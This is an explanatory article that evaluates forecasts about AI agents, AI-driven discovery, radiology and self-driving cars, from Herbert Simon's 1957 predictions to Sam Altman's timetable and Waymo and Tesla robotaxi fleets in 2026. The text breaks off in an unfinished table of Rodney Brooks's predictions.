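# Forecasts that AI agents, AI-driven discovery and robots would soon create major economic value, and how they have fared

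## What was forecast and how a forecast is graded

Since the 1950s, researchers and executives have forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) systems would do paid work, make discoveries or operate machines in the physical world, and how much that would be worth. In May 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI agents to do work in 2025, AI systems to discover new things in 2026, and robots to create serious economic value in 2027. Other executives, economists and forecasting panels have put dates on similar events, and some of those dates have now passed.

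### Altman's timetable and its later wordings

Altman gave the timetable at AI Ascent, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's yearly event for AI founders. InnMind's *Sequoia AI Ascent 2026* gives the date as 2 May 2025 and the place as San Francisco. According to Sequoia Capital's transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he was answering the last audience question, which asked only where most value creation would come from in the next 12 months. Altman first named infrastructure, smarter models and the "scaffolding" that fits AI into society. He then said 2025 would be "a year of sort of agents doing work, coding in particular", along with a few other categories. In 2026 he expected AIs "discovering new stuff", and maybe making, or helping people make, "some very large scientific discoveries". In 2027 all this would reach the physical world, and robots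 would go from "a curiosity" to "a serious economic creator of value". He called the forecast an "off the top of my head kind of guess".

His one stated reason was that most lasting economic growth comes from better scientific knowledge and then from applying it. That partly explains why discovery comes before robots, but not why each step should take a year.

Sequoia Capital also published *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, a lightly edited summary that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 drafted from the transcript. Its quotations are close to the transcript, but it omits the closing caveat and describes Altman's answer as "a surprisingly specific roadmap" and the question as one about "the timeline for these developments". Grading Altman from the summary would therefore hold him to more than he offered.

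A month later, Altman made milder forecasts for the same years in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog. He wrote that agents "that can do real cognitive work" had already arrived, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do "tasks in the real world". The change in what he forecast matters more than the added hedges. Novel insights replaced very large discoveries, and the robot forecast no longer mentioned economic value. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, so on a literal reading the 2027 forecast was true long before Altman wrote it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint in *Thanks For the Memos*, saying that whether the prediction is bold depends on the "may" and on what "tasks in the real world" means.

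The wording weakened further in November, when OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The forecast for robots seems to have slipped too. In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that their ChatGPT-like moment was two to three years away, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. This does not strictly withdraw the 2027 date, because a mass-market breakthrough is not the same event as serious economic value, but the two forecasts fit poorly together. It is probably fairest to grade the May wording as the original forecast and each revision as a new one, with less credit for foresight because its author had seen more evidence.

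### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or a limit. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defined an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

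Getting even that far in defining "agent" took a long time. Willison quotes a 1994 remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers, just as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. He collected 211 definitions from Twitter users, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Altman's favourite is "AI systems that can do work for you independently", which doesn't specify how much work or how independently. Many business people mean a replacement for an employee, which Willison dismissed as science fiction because no program can take responsibility for what it does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, instead uses a working test that requires a system to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, given a general description of the task rather than step-by-step instructions.

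The definition of "agent" can determine a forecast's grade. Willison began 2025 by predicting that agents were not going to happen. At the end of the year, in *2025*, Willison (2025) graded himself "half right", because the magic assistant that does anything its owner asks had not appeared, but systems that do useful work through several steps of tool use had.

### Statements, medians and resolution criteria

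Altman's timetable is an executive's statement. Such statements are informative because the speaker has seen unreleased systems and decides what the company builds next, but the speaker also has something to sell. In the same conversation, held in front of a room full of founders, the interviewer brought up OpenAI's plan to raise $40 billion at a valuation of $340 billion. Executives also seldom say what would prove them wrong. In September 2025, Altman said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", but he gave no date (Fortune, 2025).

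A survey median is the middle answer when many people are asked the same question, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Suppose 300 experts forecast the year of some event, and the median is 2035 but 30 of them say 2028. If the event happens in 2028, the median was seven years late, though those 30 experts were right. Readers also can't tell from the median alone whether the panel agreed or was split into two camps.

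Some forecasts come with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. Good criteria name the event, the deadline, the data source and the judge. Even a forecast in dollars needs them. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, Ma (2025) reported that Altman hinted OpenAI's revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027. If a company's revenue is $10 billion, $15 billion, $20 billion and $25 billion in four successive quarters, its revenue for the year is $70 billion, but its annualised revenue, the last quarter times four, is $100 billion. Without a rule for which figure counts, readers could disagree about whether the company hit a $100 billion target or missed it by 30%.

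Who grades a forecast also matters. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month, meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike most forecasts, this one had a date and a definition. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and declared the result, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company had succeeded "according to its own metrics". The result may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat the grading.

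Forecasters often attach a probability to a forecast, which is then usually graded by its Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One score is weak evidence of skill because unlikely things do happen, but the average over a hundred forecasts starts to separate skill from luck. Altman's essay gives no probabilities, so it can't be graded this way. Its "will likely" implies only a probability above 50%. Its "may" fits any probability above zero, so no outcome in 2027 could count against it.

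### Five measures

Most disputes over AI forecasts are about what to measure. They involve at least five quantities, and an optimist and a sceptic can each cite a true figure for a different one.

Capability is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. A common statistic for agents is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR measures. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the AI's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. In simple form the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. The best models of 2024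 had 50% horizons of under 30 minutes, by Willison's reading of METR's chart.

Deployment is the regular use of a system for real work. Typical measures are the number of users and the share of firms that use a tool. At AI Ascent, the interviewer said ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, but that is a poor measure for grading a forecast about agents because it includes everyone who types in a question. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "is immense".

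Sellers' revenue is what customers pay the companies that supply AI. Fast-growing companies prefer to quote it as annualised revenue, which is higher than their revenue over the past year.

The productivity of users is how much more people produce per hour with the tool than without it. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign who works with the tool. Altman has mostly offered anecdotes. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he told a finance audience about a coding task that would have taken an expert days and that AI did in five minutes for less than a dollar of computing. An average would also have to include the tasks on which the tool failed and the time people spent checking its work. Output is also hard to measure. Asked at AI Ascent how much of OpenAI's code AI was writing, Altman called lines of code "such an insane way" to measure it and said that AI was writing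 "the parts that actually matter". He has a point, but his answer can't be turned into a statistic.

Economists usually measure technical progress across the whole economy by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and of labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of income, total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. This figure combines any effect of AI on productivity with every other reason firms got better or worse at what they do.

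A forecast can be right on one of these measures and wrong on the next because the effect of AI shrinks at each step. Suppose coding makes up 2% of an economy's costs, agents handle half of it, and they cut the cost of that half by 20%. The saving to the economy is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Even an agent that impressed every programmer who tried it would barely show in the national accounts. Customers' habits slow the effect further. Altman expected the software business to be open to new competitors soon after OpenAI's GPT-4 model appeared in 2023, but in August 2026 he admitted that he "was wrong about a few things", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He had found that people keep buying from the same company.

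Revenue can overstate or understate AI's economic value. Firms may pay for tools for a year or two before they get anything out of them, so that revenue rises before productivity does. Or competition may push prices so low that customers get most of the benefit. Altman has compared AI to the transistor, whose value "diffused throughout all of society". If he is right, the sellers' revenue will understate what AI is worth.

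### One forecast, five criteria

The table turns two of Altman's phrases into checkable criteria. The thresholds are illustrative, and another grader could defend different ones, but not ones chosen after seeing the results.

| Measure | "Agents doing work, coding in particular", by the end of 2025 | "A serious economic creator of value", by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A coding agent on public sale has a 50% time horizon of at least two hours, on tasks that outsiders set | A general-purpose robot gets through a full shift at an unfamiliar site, with no person controlling it from a distance |
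| Deployment | A quarter of professional programmers hand whole tasks to an agent every week | Customers have 100,000 such robots in daily work, not counting pilots |
| Sellers' revenue | Coding agents earn $2 billion a year, annualised, and more than any other kind of agent | Sales and rentals reach $10 billion a year, not counting research laboratories |
| Productivity of users | In randomised trials, programmers with agents finish at least 10% more usable work per hour, checking and repairs included | Sites with robots produce the same goods at least 10% more cheaply, supervision and repairs included |
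| Output of the whole economy | Coding agents add 0.1 percentage points to a year's growth in total factor productivity | Robots add 0.1 percentage points to a year's growth in total factor productivity |

The deployment criterion for coding specifies "whole tasks" because many programmers already had software that suggested the next line, and Altman was plainly forecasting something more. The comparison with other kinds of agent reflects his expectation that coding would be "a dominant category". The last row is the harshest test, since in the made-up economy above, 0.1 points would require half of all coding to switch to agents within one year, at a saving of 10%. Altman promised nothing of the kind for 2025, and a fair grader might leave that cell blank. But he was answering a question about value creation, so the test isn't absurd. The result would come late in any case, since statisticians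 revise these figures for years.

Altman's forecast about robots is hard to grade because both "robots" and "serious" are ambiguous. If factory arms and warehouse machines count, robots were creating serious economic value well before 2025, and the forecast was already true when he made it. The phrase "from a curiosity" suggests that he meant something newer, most likely humanoid robots or other machines that can switch between jobs. Even then, the grade depends on what counts as "serious". A maker that sells a few thousand machines to paying customers has a serious business by the standards of a start-up, but an economist would see no effect on national output. The forecast could therefore be called a success by the first standard and a failure by the second, without any disagreement about the facts.

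The agent forecast is just as loosely defined. At the next AI Ascent, in April 2026, the Sequoia partner Sonya Huang declared 2026 "the year of agents", according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Either Altman had been a year early or Huang was using a stricter standard. Altman's own assessments also seem to conflict. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he said that AI had crossed into "major economic utility" over the previous few months. In August he told another interviewer that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The remarks are compatible if the first was about what the systems can usefully do and the second about how fast customers change their habits, but Altman gave no measure for either. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* pointed out that he did not say which of OpenAI's own forecasts he now considers wrong.

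## Early forecasts of machine intelligence and the end of radiology, 1957 to 2022

People were forecasting what thinking machines would do, and by when, almost as soon as there were programs to base the forecasts on. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk to a meeting of operations researchers that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that within the same period a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the forecasts.

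The chess forecast is the easiest to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. The theorem forecast is harder to grade because Simon didn't say what would make a theorem important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, in 1996, but the forecast came true beyond dispute only in the 2020s. The music forecast was, by a lenient standard, true from the start, because a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and Simon had found a "competent judge" who thought the result interesting. The psychology forecast failed, and most psychologists still state their theories in words.

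Simon was extrapolating from working programs. One found proofs of theorems, one played decent checkers, and one designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. He made the forecasts despite warning that successful examples were "still very few". They seem to have gone wrong by assuming that a first success would lead to a general one, which a 1982 magazine article called the "first-step fallacy". Simon never disowned the forecasts, and in a 1998 email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is generous unless a forecast's direction matters much more than its date, because these were ten-year forecasts and the most famous took forty years to come true.

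Simon later made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, as RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does. But Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, dates it to 1960. The later date probably comes from a 1965 book in which Simon reprinted the essay containing the forecast. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the forecast was still unfulfilled decades later.

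The passage around the quotation is more careful than its reputation, because Simon separated what machines could do from what employers would pay to have them do. He argued that even if machines could do everything, people would keep the jobs in which their advantage over machines was greatest, such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. His forecast about jobs has proved much more accurate than his forecast about machines' capabilities.

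Not everyone in the field agreed with Simon. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Some of the wilder quotations from the period are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

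By the early 1980s, excitement had moved to expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Expert systems were the first AI programs of clear economic value. They arrived soon after Simon's deadline for general ability had passed, but had almost no general ability.

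### Twenty years away

A common joke is that human-level AI is always 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this against 257 predictions made since 1950, which two Singularity Institute researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group's forecasts.

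There is some truth to the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Of 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts also disagreed with each other, often by 50 years or more. One popular explanation for the cluster is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work look important but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. There was little support for a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

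The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster reached a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries and was listed for exactly 62 predictions. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

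Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like ability, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may predict earlier dates because they have better information, or just because optimists choose to work on AGI.

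The sample has problems too. AI Impacts had 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey medians and repeat forecasts by the same person, and adding some missing predictions. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of those came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a forecast also tend to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people answering a survey, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a forecast made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group could contain only short-range forecasts.

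The data still provide decent evidence that the pioneers were too optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned data named dates less than 30 years away, the median for all the predictions. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The evidence for a lasting habit of naming dates 20 years away is much weaker, since most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another.

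None of this applies easily to Altman's timetable. Armstrong and Sotala distrusted experts mainly because people develop good judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI must wait decades to find out. Forecasts one to three years ahead, like Altman's and many in recent surveys and tournaments, can be checked much sooner.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

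Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology is easier to test because it concerned one profession and had a fairly short deadline. Hinton helped to develop deep learning, in which networks of simple computing units learn from large numbers of examples, and later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, also quotes him comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down.

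Hinton also said it might take ten years, a qualification that most retellings omit, so his deadlines were 2021 and 2026. A contributor to the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* put the second deadline in November 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted, within his own field, that software would diagnose from images better than people. His advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs, and it also required assumptions about what hospitals do, which he had no special expertise in. Hinton gave no figure for employment, but a radiology residency lasts five or six years, so his advice made sense only if demand for new radiologists was going to collapse by about the time a trainee of 2016 finished.

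### The jobs

American radiologists remain in demand. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported that the number enrolled with Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes a lower estimate from the economist Christoph Herpfer, that the number of active radiologists grew by about 10% over the past decade. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and a recruiting firm counted 7,469 open posts in May 2026.

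American hospitals also expanded training in diagnostic radiology. They offered 1,241 first-year posts in 2026, about 3% more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* (2026). However, the number of applicants was 14% below its 2023 peak.

The rise in the number of radiologists is weaker evidence than it appears, because the population grew too. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022. Without AI, the number might even have been higher. But the shortage of radiologists contradicts the forecast that hospitals would need no new ones.

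The forecast may have made that shortage slightly worse. Wachter writes that students came to see the field as too risky, and that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020. The number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024.

### The capability

On the narrowest reading, Hinton's forecast came true within about a year. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since sold models that detect hundreds of conditions more accurately than radiologists in benchmark tests.

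Most of these models, however, are built to detect one finding in one type of scan, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong with the patient. Wachter describes a demonstration in which software found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, because its makers had not trained it on the second bone. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. The five-year forecast was therefore wrong about whether software could do the whole job of reading scans, as well as about employment.

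Breast screening shows why good trial results don't guarantee that software will help in clinics. Software to help read mammograms did well in trials in the 1990s, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Doctors seem to have deferred to the software. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using such software caught barely half of the malignant tumours, while a second group reading the same films without it caught 68%.

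Against that history, the recent Swedish trial is impressive. It randomly assigned women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system assessed each mammogram first. One radiologist then read those the AI rated low-risk, and two read the rest. In the interim results, for about 80,000 women, radiologists detected 20% more cancers in the AI group and did 44% less reading. Using one reader instead of two halves the reading for a mammogram, which implies that about 88% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader.

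Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI improves detection than that it reduces the number of dangerous cancers missed.

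It is good evidence for AI working with a radiologist, but it doesn't test Hinton's original claim, because a person still read every mammogram. The labour saving would be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Why the work did not disappear

Reading scans is a smaller part of the job than outsiders tend to assume. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. (Radiologists who read scans remotely all day are presumably more exposed.)

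Radiologists' caseloads also rose, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper to produce. As a rough estimate, if AI cut all reading time by the 44% seen in Sweden, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's working time (0.36 × 0.44), since reading takes up 36% of it. If caseloads then rose by 25% and other tasks rose with them, total work would be about 5% higher than before (0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05), and the profession would need slightly more people.

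Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive at reading plain X-rays and 98% more productive at reading CT scans, and no one lost their job. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Reading scans faster won't always create that much extra demand, but it has before.

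The law and insurance would hold back even excellent software. The US Food and Drug Administration has much stricter requirements for systems that work without a doctor, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts, and many insurers now refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. One of the few autonomous systems on the market checks for eye disease in people with diabetes, and its maker promises to pay for the software's mistakes.

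People disagree about how much of radiologists' work these rules protect. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do so at any meaningful scale. The disagreement is hard to settle because the rules let few hospitals try it. Up to 2021, the software's limits seem enough to explain why AI had not replaced radiologists. By 2026 the rules probably matter more, at least in screening.

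Gans argues that radiology's survival, despite its exposure to AI, should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. This holds only if other workers have protections like those of radiologists. Programmers, for example, can work without a licence and don't need an insurer to approve their code.

### Hinton's own verdict

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly (Lohr 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that in a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most scans. The Swedish trial supports that forecast, but it differs from his 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The five-year date was wrong even if the claim covered only image analysis.

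AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists as "missed" because the number of radiologists went up. The verdict is right for 2021, but the number of radiologists doesn't measure whether they read scans better than software does. Wachter thinks Hinton badly misjudged the profession, but he suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans. He expects that to take several decades.

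## Forecasts of self-driving cars, 2015 to 2026

Self-driving cars have the longest completed record of dated forecasts about AI in the physical world. The best-known promises were made from 2015 to 2019 and nearly all fell due by 2022, so their outcomes are known. Like Altman's timetable, most came from people who were building or selling the technology.

### What the companies promised

| Forecast | Promise | Outcome |
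|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project (now Waymo), 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | In 2020 the public could ride without a driver only in some suburbs of Phoenix |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | At the end of 2017 every Tesla still needed a driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car without steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | No such car appeared, and Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
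| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | In 2021 people still drove nearly all of them |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise would launch taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022, suspended them in 2023 and closed in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | Waymo had about 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
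| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure", Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | Tesla had none in 2020, and about 30 when its service began in 2025 |

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was less arbitrary than it looks now. Tesla had already sold hundreds of thousands of cars that Musk said had all the necessary hardware, and he expected a software update to turn them into taxis. But the whole forecast depended on that update working. When the software turned out not to be good enough, Tesla had no robotaxis, whereas a company building them one by one might have had a few thousand.

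The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives made about self-driving cars in this period. By the end of 2025, 18 of them had fallen due and none had come true, even late (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). He chose the forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so they aren't a fair sample, and he uses a strict definition of self-driving.

Musk continued to miss his forecasts. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he said only that the fleet would double, which meant about 60. He had also wanted Tesla to open in six more cities by the end of 2025, but it opened in none.

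### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned mostly by Google's parent Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. At the end of October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities and listed another 15 as "up next", according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its recent forecasts have a mixed record. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo promised to open five named cities to riders in 2026, and it had done so by September. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. It had added nine by late October, so it will probably miss that target by a wide margin.

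Waymo's fleet has roughly 4,000 cars. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, which puts about two thirds of the cars in the three oldest markets. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026) reports more than 500,000 rides a week. The figures for California are firmer because companies must report to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

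The business is still small and loses money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller ventures, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter. In California, Waymo drove 47.9% of its miles that quarter without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. It may have added cars faster than customers, or it may be getting cars ready for new areas.

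#### Remote helpers

The cars also rely on human workers. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes customer agents who talk to riders, remote staff who give instructions when a car's software can't handle a situation, such as telling it to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go to the cars for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

In January Brooks wrote that a remote person was believed to step in every few miles. The California data suggest that this rate is far too high. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or about 4 per 100 rides and one every 206 miles. The true rate is higher if helpers also answer questions while a car keeps moving. If each stop takes a helper five minutes, the stops required about 13,500 hours of work. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so an average of about six helpers would be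 busy at once, for more than 2,000 cars. That figure excludes the other two crews and everyone waiting for a call, but it is tiny compared with a driver in every car. The rate per mile did not improve between the second quarter and the third.

The bigger problem is that cars can all need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections across the city. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that this is hard to undo if helpers deal with each car separately. Waymo said it would give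 the cars information about outages so they could proceed with less help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo stopped using freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents and began returning to them at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August before reaching a record in September. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles for the quarter, counting any contact however minor, which was the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

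#### Tesla

Tesla's service began in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The company has since removed these employees from at least some of the cars. By Tesla's count, its cars in Dallas drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026, and those in Austin drove more. On 3 September, it put dozens of Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, on Austin's streets, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

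The size of the working fleet is unclear, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on the Texas state register in mid-November. Bloomberg estimated in September that only about 500 Waymos were in service in Texas, and growth since then is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, of which riders had logged 518. Riders will have missed some, so the number in use was probably between those two figures.

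Tesla said at its shareholder meeting on 3 December that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. It had claimed one million unsupervised miles in September, so the larger figure probably includes miles driven with a monitor aboard. Musk also said Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month, although the software that would let an owner free a stuck car is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla's 2019 plan for customers' own cars to earn money as taxis still has no start date.

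### Brooks's predictions of 1 January 2018

While the executives were promising self-driving taxis by 2019 or 2021, Brooks published a table forecasting much slower progress and committed to grading it every year until 2050. He had worked in robotics and AI for four decades, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In his table, "NET 2028" means an event will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means it will happen by 2031, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050.

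| Entry on driverless taxis, shortened | No earlier than | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
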